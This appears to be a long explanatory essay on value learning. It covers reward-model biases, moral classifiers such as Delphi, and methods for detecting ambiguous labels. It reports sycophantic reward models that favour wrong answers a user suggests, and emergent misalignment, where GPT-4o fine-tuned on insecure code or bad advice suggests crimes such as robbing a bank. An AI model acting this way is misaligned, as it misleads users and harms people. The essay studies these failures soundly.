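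To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions for which a reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a user's suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. A lack of knowledge cannot explain the change, because the models had ranked the answers correctly without the suggestion. Raters' labels are a likely source of this bias, but the test cannot confirm that because it measures only the finished models.

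The last feature is how typical an answer is of a particular language model, which few developers would think to check. Fein and colleagues measured this for 4,800 answers and ten language models, and compared it with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but for particular pairs of a reward model and a language model they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on length or hedging, because nobody changed the style while keeping the content fixed. The correlations may arise because some language models write better answers.

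Other audits in 2026 found different biases in different models. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) split RewardBench, a standard benchmark, by whether the better answer was longer. The reward model FsfairX was right 95.1% of the time when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was not. Another model, GRM, was almost equally accurate in both cases, at 89.9% and 89.3%.

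So FsfairX seems to favour length, while the newer models tested by Fein and colleagues penalise it. The result also depends on the type of test. Those newer models penalised padding in maths, but gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers on a collection of varied questions, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer answers to open questions are often more complete, so a positive correlation does not show that a model rewards length for its own sake. An experiment that changes only the length is better evidence.

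A large reward model with a high benchmark score can still take shortcuts. Shinoda and colleagues also tested INF, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that had the top score on RewardBench, 96.6%. On RM-Bench, it picked the better answer in 92.8% of pairs where that answer had the more elaborate style, but in only 52.4% of pairs where the worse answer did, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

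The effect on a trained chatbot can be smaller than these gaps suggest. Shinoda and colleagues trained the same language model on preferences chosen by INF and by FsfairX, which scored 86.7% on RewardBench, ten points below INF. Against answers from GPT-4 Turbo, the two chatbots won 49.6% and 49.7% of comparisons. After a correction for length, INF's chatbot was ahead by about 3 points.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on real users' votes in cases where style and preference conflict. The models agreed with the users between 20.3% and 50.7% of the time. The lowest-scoring model chose the rejected answer in about four out of five pairs. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the five models scored between 44.6% and 60.0%.

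Both tests use cases selected for difficulty, so their scores don't estimate everyday accuracy. But reinforcement learning also selects for high-scoring answers, even those that were rare in the original comparisons.

None of these models relies on style alone, unlike the network in the tank story. The newer models tested by Fein and colleagues chose the correct maths answer in 75% to 85% of cases when length did not help identify it. They have learned a good deal about correctness, but they also use incidental features, whose weight varies by model and subject.

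### Classifiers trained on moral verdicts

The reward models above learned from general preferences, but other researchers trained language models directly on moral judgements. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality.

For everyday morality, paid workers wrote short scenarios in which a narrator does something clearly wrong, and others in which the narrator does not. Other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded scenarios without strong agreement. They took longer scenarios from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the narrator was in the wrong, keeping only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. These precautions remove much of the ambiguity in the labels, but they do not determine which features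 a model will use.

The researchers tested each model on an ordinary test set and on a "hard" one, which they had filtered to reduce incidental cues.

| Model | Everyday morality, ordinary test | Everyday morality, hard test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 51.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-3, with a few examples in its prompt | 73.3% | 66.0% |

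Guessing would score 50%, so BERT-base had learned almost nothing that worked on the hard set. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because this kind of filtering keeps examples that models tend to get wrong. GPT-3 scored lowest of the four models on the ordinary test but highest on the hard one. It was much larger than the others. It also had not been fine-tuned on the labels, so it had less opportunity to learn their incidental cues.

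For well-being, the models learned from pairs of scenarios, one more pleasant than the other, using the same loss as a reward model. RoBERTa-large ranked 79.5% of ordinary test pairs correctly, but small changes of wording could mislead it. For example, it gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a score of −1.7, although both describe the same cup. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores predict that 87% of people would prefer the first.

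The model also scored some larger prizes below smaller ones. Winning $100,000 scored 15.2, winning $101,000 scored 14.9 and winning $101,101 scored 11.5. It rated the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident involving the narrator. A policy that acted on these scores would turn down money and accept the end of humanity to avoid a crash. The models are old and small by current standards, but the example shows that a score can rank most pairs correctly and still be badly wrong at the extremes, which is where maximising the score leads.

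A year later, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington applied the approach on a larger scale. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a model they trained on 1.7 million examples of everyday judgements. Most came from a collection of 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am", which crowd workers had written about situations from Reddit, an advice column and short stories. They also used part of ETHICS, along with a set of short moral stories and a set of posts labelled for social bias.

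Delphi's 1.7 million examples contain far fewer separate human judgements. The researchers turned statements into questions, added context, reversed some verdicts and varied the grammar, so that "eating pizza" might also appear as "ate pizza". They did this partly to stop Delphi's answers from changing with the wording. Such variations can rule out a shortcut based on grammar, but they add no new judgements about what is right.

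Delphi gave acceptable answers for 92.8% of unseen examples. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with 60.2% for GPT-3, but GPT-3 had no examples in its prompt for that figure, and they scored it differently. With 30 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 reached 82.8% on the same human evaluation as Delphi.

A better test for shortcuts is to change the context of an act and see whether the model's verdict changes when it should. The researchers wrote 259 such cases by altering the context of simple acts. Delphi was right on 88.7% of them, and the better version of GPT-3 on 75.4%. Delphi judged it rude to ignore a friend's phone call but acceptable after a fight with that friend. It objected to mowing the lawn at night, but not for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere. A model that relied only on words such as "ignoring" or "night" could not have made these distinctions.

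*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical response, points out that some of the training judgements are not about morality. Delphi's answers were similarly mixed, with "dangerous" for throwing a metal ball and "rude" for throwing a meatball. Judgements about safety, manners and ethics all went on a single scale from good to bad, so a "bad" label does not show which of them the worker had in mind.

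The critics also argue that averaging many people's judgments produces contradictions. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports the related objection that an average often reflects the majority's view, which may be wrong. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of people's moral judgments, not of what is right, and accept that it can pick up prejudices its crowd workers share.

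Members of the public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and Jiang and colleagues describe the results as surprisingly good but biased. They replaced the public version with a revision called Delphi+, which they consider an improvement. The held-out test did not show this improvement. Delphi scored 80.4% and Delphi+ 80.2% at sorting cases into good, bad or a matter of personal choice.

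## Does a model that already knows human concepts escape the problem?

The toy learner that tracked smiles instead of welfare started with both weights at zero, so it could learn only from the labels. Before developers train a language model on any value labels, it has already learned to predict a large share of human writing, including novels, court judgments, advice columns and arguments about ethics. It could hardly do this well without some internal representation of harm, kindness and honesty. The labels would then only have to indicate which of the model's existing concepts the developers mean, and a few might be enough.

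The most serious objection to the argument by Yudkowsky and Soares is that, although many rules fit the labels, a model that already knows human concepts will not choose among them as blindly as the toy learner did.

### How three examples can be enough

Children do something similar when they learn words. In the talk *How to Grow a Mind* (2011), the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum pointed out that young children can learn a word's meaning from one or a few examples, far fewer than conventional learning machines needed. Tenenbaum and colleagues explain how in an article with the same title (2011).

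Suppose a child hears the word "horse" applied to three different kinds of horse. The word could mean all horses, all horses except Clydesdales (a heavy breed), or all animals. Three animals picked at random would hardly ever all be horses, so the examples make "all animals" unlikely. The child's earlier sense of what makes a natural category makes the version without Clydesdales unlikely too, which leaves "all horses" as the best guess.

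Invented numbers can illustrate how quickly this works. The child knows 100 kinds of animal, 10 of them horses, and at first considers "all horses" and "all animals" equally likely, each 100 times as likely as "all horses except Clydesdales". If the examples are drawn at random from what the word covers, the probability of any particular three is (1/10)³ for "all horses", (1/9)³ for "all horses except Clydesdales" and (1/100)³ for "all animals". Multiplying these by the starting odds and rescaling gives the table.

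| Meaning of "horse" | Before any example | After one horse | After three horses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All horses | 49.8% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| All horses except Clydesdales | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| All animals | 49.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |

The examples slightly favour the version without Clydesdales, and more examples of other breeds would favour it further. It stays improbable only because of the child's prior beliefs. Prior knowledge can therefore make one rule more probable than another that fits the labels equally well, which the labels alone can't do. Similarly, a model trained on text about forced smiles and contented people who seldom smile need not assign equal probability to the 64 rules that fit the thriving people and the rubble.

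In 2015, Soares cited Tenenbaum's work as a possible guide for value learners and suggested that a system with a good enough model of humans may already have the data to work out that people care more about whether a happy-looking figure has a brain than about the breeze nearby. The difficulty would be getting the system to use that information in exactly the right way.

### Would a machine form the same concepts?

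The objection holds only if the model's concepts match human ones. In *Alignment By Default*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) gives a reason to expect this, known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. A natural abstraction is a concept that summarises the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no detectable difference a kilometre away, because random motion in the air hides its effects, but knowing that it is a tree allows many predictions about other trees. A predictor with limited capacity does better if it keeps the summary and discards the molecular detail. Different networks, and people, should therefore arrive at many of the same concepts. Wentworth points out that networks of various designs have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees.

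Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. This may seem unlikely, since evolution assembled human values from whatever happened to help reproduction. But evolution assembled trees in the same haphazard way, and the concept "tree" is still a useful summary of them.

Wentworth has since narrowed the claim to say that the things people value are probably natural abstractions, leaving open whether "human values" is one. This matters for the objection because a model could have clear concepts of a person and of suffering without a clear concept of how much each should count against the other.

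A model that has the right concept also needs that concept to be easier for training to use than its rivals. In the earlier calculation, the smile signal was three times as strong as the welfare signal. If pretraining made the two equally strong, the learner would give a smiling machine a 50% chance of being good. If it made the welfare signal twice as strong as the smile signal, the chance would fall to about 6%.

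### Barnett's case against the older argument

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4 should have made Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues more optimistic. Barnett accepts that they always expected a very capable machine to understand human values, and that they saw getting it to act on those values as a further difficulty. But they also described a problem in between, that of obtaining a function that takes any outcome and returns roughly the value an ordinary person would give it. A machine can understand values without supplying such a function, because it might lie or stay silent.

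In Barnett's view, GPT-4 came close to supplying one. People could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible judgement in plain words, and it generally did what users meant instead of what they literally wrote. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares had used this scene as a fairly realistic picture of AI failure, but Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at tasks of this kind.

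Barnett asks only that the function be about as good as human judgement, and thinks it unfair to demand more, because the older essays described the target as the judgements people would make themselves. This is a reasonable reading of those essays. But Soares's argument is about the highest-scoring outcome, and a small error in the function can be enough to make that outcome bad. The smiling machines, for example, displaced all the people even though each machine scored only a five-hundredth as much as a person.

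### Understanding a value and acting on it

Soares's paper already contained the best-known reply, which is that a machine could work out exactly what its designers intended and have no reason to do it. Similarly, people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but knowing this does not make them disapprove of contraceptives.

Yudkowsky made the same reply in the comments on Barnett's essay. He argued that predicting what people will approve of was always going to be easy for a superintelligence, and that the hard part is getting the same content into its preferences. The complexity of human values makes this harder, he said, because there is more to get across. One commenter summed up Barnett's answer as a very short instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good. Another objected that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is just as short and solves nothing.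 Others called this a poor comparison because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

The comparison is weak for chatbots. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so the reward model can use whatever the language model learned about kindness when it scores an answer, and the score directly changes the policy. Understanding and motivation are therefore connected, unlike in Soares's imagined machine. The connection can still fail, since the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right even though its reward was correct.

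Another commenter, Vojta Kovařík, granted that current models care about human preferences in some sense. Kovařík thought the important questions were whether they would still do so under much stronger optimisation, and whether they would generalise to what people want or only to what people approve of.

### The wrong concepts are in there too

A model trained on a wide range of text has a concept of a good answer. It also has concepts of an answer that a rater would approve of, an answer that sounds true, and an answer that a confident expert would give. The labels could fit any of these concepts.

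Wentworth's essay treats this as the main obstacle. A learner can fit the labels better by modelling the labelling process itself, like the reporter that predicts what a rater believes. For the learner to settle on the concept of human values instead, the labels have to be good enough to indicate that concept but noisy enough that the learner never learns to model how people produced them. Wentworth thinks there may be no level of label quality that meets both conditions.

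A rough calculation shows how few mistaken labels could lead a learner to the wrong rule. Suppose it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for "the answer is good" over "a rater would approve of the answer". Correct labels fit both rules equally well, so they don't change the odds. Then a persuasive falsehood fools a rater, who labels it "good". If the first rule gives such a label a probability of 2% and the second gives it 98%, this one label multiplies the odds in favour of approval by 49. Two such labels multiply them by 2,401, which makes approval the more probable rule, at 71%. Raters who are fooled 2% of the time would, on average, supply two such labels in the first hundred. Random errors would not have this effect, because neither rule predicts them. A small set of labels could therefore be safer than a large one that contains this systematic error.

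Before chatbots were in wide use, Wentworth guessed that the labelling step had a 10–20% chance of success if the model already had a simple representation of values, and that the whole path had about a 10% chance.

Fein and colleagues tested reward models that ranked answers correctly until a user suggested a wrong one. The models therefore had the relevant knowledge, but rival concepts still influenced their rankings.

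Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, directly tested whether a language model judges claims by their truth or their plausibility. They gave the model a prompt containing claims marked true or false. The true claims all sounded true, and the false ones, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", all sounded false, so the labels could equally have marked truth or plausibility. They then asked the model about common misconceptions and about claims that sound wrong but are right, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

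The researchers repeated the test on checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. Some checkpoints followed truth, while others from only slightly earlier or later followed plausibility. In an arithmetic version, the answers to the example questions happened to run 1, 2, 3, so a model could either do the next sum or just add one to the last answer. The 32-billion-parameter model OLMo3 got 81% of these right at one checkpoint, 0% after another 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and 82% after 20 billion more. The model could clearly do the sums, but at the middle checkpoint it copied the pattern instead. Larger models made such mistakes less often, though they showed the same instability on harder tasks.

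### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior far beyond that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

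Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these, asked them 44 unrelated questions, and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a small model, with 14 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers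 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after training on wrong answers. The most influential of these is active in ordinary text when morally dubious characters use toxic speech. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

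The researchers propose that the model learned many characters from its pretraining text. A character who gives harmful advice makes the harmful training answers more probable, so fine-tuning strengthens that character, including its other behaviour. Reinforcement learning had the same effect, even though it supplied only a score for each answer and no bad answers to copy. This suggests that training can easily bring out the character.

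In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such persona features to recurring stories about villains and domination in a sample of one million web documents. Strengthening individual features in four open models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

This supports half of the objection. The labels pointed to an abstract concept the model already had, rather than to a surface property of Python code. A few labels were enough to reverse this. About 120 examples of secure code brought the misalignment score down to 0.1%, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice brought it down to 0.5%. But the concept was much broader than the people who chose the training data would have guessed, since they could see the labels but not the concepts that the labels might select.

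A defender of the objection could fairly answer that these labels were bad on purpose, and that a person who watched a programmer slip flaws into other people's code would also suspect malice. The data for a real value learner would be mostly sound. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers to see how much error a data set can contain before a model trained on it becomes misaligned. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only at 75% for code. The toxic feature was already more active at 5%, when the models still passed every test. Ordinary human-written data made models broadly misaligned only if the models had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to start with.

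### Is it really a character?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on a general evil character. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it reads a text) were from the average for the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to that average. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 for no relation, averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer of each network, so single answers are probably harder to predict than the −0.73 average suggests.

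If the model had simply become evil, distance should not matter. It hardly mattered for models that the researchers instructed to be evil, where the average correlation was −0.08. The models also did not all share one internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues reduced a medical-advice model's misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3% by removing its own direction, but the rate rose to 15.3% when they instead removed the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code.

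They also rewrote the same content in different formats, for example turning bad medical advice into a programming task. On average, the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment than the advice format. Format is an incidental feature, so this result counts against the hope that labels will select a concept by its meaning.

The two accounts overlap. Wang and colleagues also found that different data sets strengthened different sets of features and led to different kinds of bad behaviour, which fits several characters better than one. Both accounts imply that the state of the model before fine-tuning largely determines what it learns from the labels. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. They tried several learning schedules, but none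 produced a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed much better aligned elsewhere.

### Teaching one good value at a time

Developers normally want to teach good values, so a closer test is to teach one good value and see what happens to the rest. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues ran this test in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They had enough public preference data to train on 49 of them. For each of the 49, they trained four base models with direct preference optimization on 4,000 comparisons and, separately, with fine-tuning on demonstrations. They then tested every trained model on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions.

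The score for each pair of values is the share of the possible change that training produced. If the original model acts on a value in 60% of the scenarios and the trained model does so in 80%, training has produced half of the possible increase, and the score is 0.5. If the trained model acts on it in only 30%, training has produced half of the possible decrease, and the score is −0.5.

Liu and colleagues then tested ways to predict these scores before training. One method compared the written definitions of two values, using a standard measure of similarity in meaning. Its correlation with the real results was 0.05, which is practically useless. Another method had the base model write answers that support a value and answers that oppose it, and took the difference between the activations for the two. Values whose differences point in similar directions should affect each other. The best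 methods that used the model's internals this way reached a correlation of 0.45. No method based on similarity could exceed 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas teaching kindness may change honesty more than teaching honesty changes kindness.

The gap is large, even though the researchers had removed near-duplicates from the list of values, which took away the easiest cases for the written definitions. It suggests that the model's own concepts govern how a lesson spreads, as the objection says, but that these concepts are not organised as the definitions would suggest. A developer who writes "be considerate towards third parties" and collects labels to match can't tell from the words which other values will shift. Activations help predict this, but a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking.

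Training a model on particular traits can have unexpected effects on its other behaviour, both good and bad. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories, and another in which training on particular good traits improved behaviour broadly. Developers are also trying to influence these effects, and Anthropic, for example, trains models on the reasons for a verdict.

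One result supports the natural abstraction hypothesis. Liu and colleagues mapped which values each trained model represents as similar, and the maps agreed closely across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. But all the models came from two families and were presumably trained on much the same internet text, so the agreement may come from that shared text rather than the structure of the world.

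The maps also helped predict whether a model would return to its trained values after a reply that violated them. The researchers trained versions of one model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted such a reply into each version's conversations as if the model had written it. Models trained on sets of similar values were more likely to return to those values afterwards (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the written definitions did not predict this.

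### The same labels at different moments

Even a single model's concepts change during pretraining. In September 2026 Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of OLMo3 checkpoints on the same insecure code and measured how much probability each gave to misaligned answers on unrelated questions. The fine-tuning made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly as pretraining went on. The models' scores on common benchmarks stayed stable throughout, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have missed the changes. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the representations linking bad code to bad conduct can suddenly break and later recover.

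A model may therefore contain a concept that training on labels cannot draw on at the point in training when developers apply them. The effect of good labels also depends on the checkpoint. Wen and colleagues gave two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 the same further training, on 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 about safety. They then tried to trick each into continuing a harmful answer that had already been started for it. The checkpoint taken after 4.5 trillion tokens resisted 53% of the time, and the one taken after 4.9 trillion resisted 21%. The researchers had picked these two because one did consistently well and the other consistently badly on the simpler tests, so the difference between two typical checkpoints is probably smaller.

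## Can the learner notice the ambiguity and ask?

Pretraining can make a model more likely to learn the intended rule, but not reliably, since the result varies even between checkpoints of one model. A more cautious learner would look for cases that its examples leave open and ask a person about them. Soares calls this problem ambiguity identification, which means finding the dimensions of a set of labelled outcomes on which the labels give little information. Taylor and colleagues add that the system should ask its users only when it has to. In their version of the tank story, a good learner would notice that it had seen no Soviet tanks on a cloudy day and ask for clarification.

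A learner can ask many questions and still miss the ambiguity. Suppose a tank recogniser has learned to label bright pictures as tanks, and it asks only about borderline cases, which might be blank grey rectangles of medium brightness. The user answers "no tank" every time, and the recogniser only refines its brightness threshold. A single picture of a tank in dull weather would be a better question, because the answer could show whether the user's labels depend on tanks or on brightness.

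### Ways to measure doubt

A Bayesian classifier keeps a probability for every rule it considers instead of settling on one. If "tank" and "bright" are equally likely explanations of the labels, it gives a tank in dull weather a 50% probability of a positive label, which can trigger a question. This works only if the classifier has the right variables, such as one for how much the light level matters. A classifier with no variable for brains cannot represent uncertainty about whether brains matter. Ordinary neural networks do not keep such probabilities, and Taylor and colleagues describe them as notoriously overconfident.

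An active learner keeps all the rules that fit the labels well enough and asks for labels on cases where those rules disagree. Most guarantees for this method assume either that the set of rules is very simple or that new cases come from a distribution the learner can sample during training. Both assumptions can fail once the system is in use. Taylor and colleagues imagine that the Soviets learn about the tank recogniser and start to disguise their tanks, much as spammers reword their messages to get past a filter. A value learner can also create cases unlike its training cases through its own actions, since smiling machines may not exist until the system builds them.

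Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible verdicts instead of a single one. The method sets aside some labelled cases and measures how well the learner's outputs fit them. For a new case, it keeps every verdict that fits about as well. The set then contains the true verdict at about the rate the user chooses, such as 95% of the time. An ambiguous case should produce a set containing both "good" and "bad".

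The guarantee requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that shuffling their order would make no detectable difference. Smiling machines are not exchangeable with people and rubble. Suppose the learner gave the right verdict a probability of at least 90% on 95% of the cases set aside. The toy learner that mostly tracked smiles gave a smiling machine a 97.5% probability of being good, so the set for that machine would contain only "good", and the learner would not ask anyone about it. Taylor and colleagues also consider 95% too low where one error could be disastrous. A system that makes 10,000 decisions at that rate would miss the true verdict about 500 times.

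KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", comes closest to a framework for noticing ambiguity and asking about it. A KWIK learner gives a verdict only if all its remaining rules agree. Otherwise, it outputs a special symbol to request the label from a person. New cases do not need to resemble the old ones. If the labels contain no errors, each answer eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with ten candidate rules asks at most nine questions.

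However, KWIK learning requires one of the candidate rules to be correct. Suppose the only candidates are "good if it smiles" and "good if it has a brain". Both classify a miserable person forcing a smile as good, so the learner makes that mistake without asking. Efficient KWIK algorithms also exist only for simple sets of rules, such as short lists or weighted sums of a few features. In a variant that allows every candidate to be wrong, the number of labels needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for weighted sums.

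### How many questions would it take?

In the earlier example with three features, 64 rules fit the labels, and the learner can find the right one by asking six questions, one for each unlabelled kind of case. With k yes-or-no features that always occur together in training, the examples cover two of the 2^k kinds of case, leaving 2^k − 2 unlabelled. If any rule is possible, the answer about one kind gives no information about another, so the learner has to ask about all of them.

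The learner needs far fewer questions if it can assume something about the form of the rule. Suppose a case is good only if it has every feature in some unknown group. The learner then needs one question per feature, asking whether a case with all the other features is still good. If a single unknown feature decides the verdict, the learner can ask about a case with half of the candidate features. The answer shows which half contains the deciding feature, and each further question halves the list again.

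| Assumption about the rule | Questions with 3 features | With 10 features | With 20 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 1,022 | 1,048,574 |
| Every feature in some group must be present | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| One feature decides | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Asking the largest number of questions in the table would take about two years at one question a minute, day and night. A system could save time by asking only about cases that come up, as a KWIK learner does, but a machine that searches for the highest-scoring outcome will keep producing new kinds of cases.

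Even when a learner has only a modest number of questions, it can ask the important ones too late. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind, but nothing in the labels shows this. If the system asked one question about each of 1,000 features in random order, the question about brains would come about 500th on average.

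Before asking its first question, the learner therefore needs a list of features that includes the important ones, some limit on how they can combine, and an estimate of which ones people are likely to care about. One possible source of this prior knowledge is the structure of human values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a machine can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour, because human values have a rational structure that generates them. For example, a machine that knows someone values their health, and believes that sleep is good for health, could guess without asking that this person values sleep. Such guesses could reduce the number of questions it has to ask, though the machine would still need some values to start from.

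### Training rules to disagree

Diversify and Disambiguate (Lee et al., 2022) trains a network to find several rules that fit the labels but disagree on new cases, without listing the rules in advance. In its running example, every photographed cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could use either the animal or the background.

The network has a shared body that computes features and several "heads", each of which turns those features into its own verdict. Training has two goals:

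1. Every head should predict the correct labels for the training photographs.
2. The heads' verdicts should be statistically independent on a second collection of photographs, which nobody has labelled and in which some cows stand on sand and some camels on grass.

The researchers enforce independence by penalising mutual information, a measure of how much one head's verdict reveals about another's. If the second collection contains all four combinations equally often, a head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background share 0 bits. Two heads that both use the background share 1 bit, even if they always give opposite verdicts. The penalty therefore pushes the heads towards different features, not just opposite answers. An optional term stops a head from giving the same verdict to every new photograph.

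To choose between the heads, the method ranks the unlabelled photographs by how strongly the heads disagree. A person labels the top few, which might include a cow on sand, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. The main experiments used two heads and 16 labels, but a single label was enough in one test, where each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. In that test, a person could also choose the head without any new labels, from a map of the image regions each head used.

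Lee and colleagues made a hard test by altering Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures, so that every waterbird in the training set appeared over water and every landbird over land. They then measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

| Method, with two heads or two networks | Accuracy on the worst combination |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
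| Ordinary ensemble, with labels to pick the better network | 36.0% |
| Diversify and Disambiguate | 82.4% |

The extra labels barely helped the ordinary ensemble, because its two networks had learned much the same rule and neither was good. With only 4 labels from the new distribution, Diversify and Disambiguate did better than two other methods that used 128. It also reached 90.4% accuracy at detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the labelled data, compared with 86.7% for the next-best method.

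The method did less well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the incidental feature does not always accompany the label. It reached 55.0% on the worst group. An older method reached 81.1% when developers tuned it using labels for the incidental feature, but 40.6% without those labels.

The main limitation is that the second collection, though it needs no labels, must contain cases where one feature appears without the other. Photographers can easily find a cow on a beach, but a developer who wants a value learner to separate smiling from welfare needs pictures or descriptions of smiling things that do not fare well, and has to realise that this combination matters. Soares's worry about cases nobody thinks to include therefore applies here too, although unlabelled data are much cheaper to collect widely.

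### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes, pursued a similar idea with Rebecca Gorman and others at the company Aligned AI. They call it concept extrapolation, which means safely extending a concept from the setting where a system learned it to a more general one.

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, use the definition of death to explain why concept extrapolation is needed. For a long time a stopped heart accompanied all the other signs of death, so it served as the definition. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing their patients. The researchers say a concept "splinters" when features that used to occur together no longer do. They think this can happen to any concept outside mathematics,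 including those that matter to people's values.

*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, an undated post by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, recreates the tank story. The researchers collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests on dark days, and fine-tuned CLIP, a large pretrained image model, to tell them apart. It separated the training pictures perfectly but failed on less biased ones, because it relied on brightness. This is some evidence against Gwern's view that a modern network would be unlikely to make this mistake, though the researchers built the data set to provoke it. Their own algorithm then found a second explanation for the labels. A person could tell which explanation was about tanks by looking at only the two pictures on which the explanations disagreed most. When a reader asked how the algorithm worked, the reply was that a paper was forthcoming.

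*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a public test that Aligned AI also released, the HappyFaces data set of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and the others always carry "SAD". The unlabelled pictures include some conflicts, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without being told that these are the two features. A person can then say which classifier was meant, which settles the rule for all the pictures instead of the label of just one.

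The task is harder when fewer of the unlabelled pictures are conflicts. Aligned AI's best result was an average accuracy of 92.5% when 10% of the unlabelled pictures were conflicts. Its score averaged over conflict shares from 0% to 30% was 0.903 out of 1. An algorithm can get about 75% with little understanding of the task. For example, if two classifiers both detect the word, one will be right about the word 100% of the time and the other will be right about the expression 50% of the time, for an average of 75%.

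Diversify and Disambiguate works best on this test when about half of the unlabelled pictures are conflicts. This may be because it penalises mutual information between its heads. When half the pictures are conflicts, the two correct classifiers are independent, so their mutual information is 0 bits. If only 10% are conflicts, the classifiers agree on the other 90% and their mutual information rises to 0.53 bits, so the penalty pushes the heads away from the correct pair.

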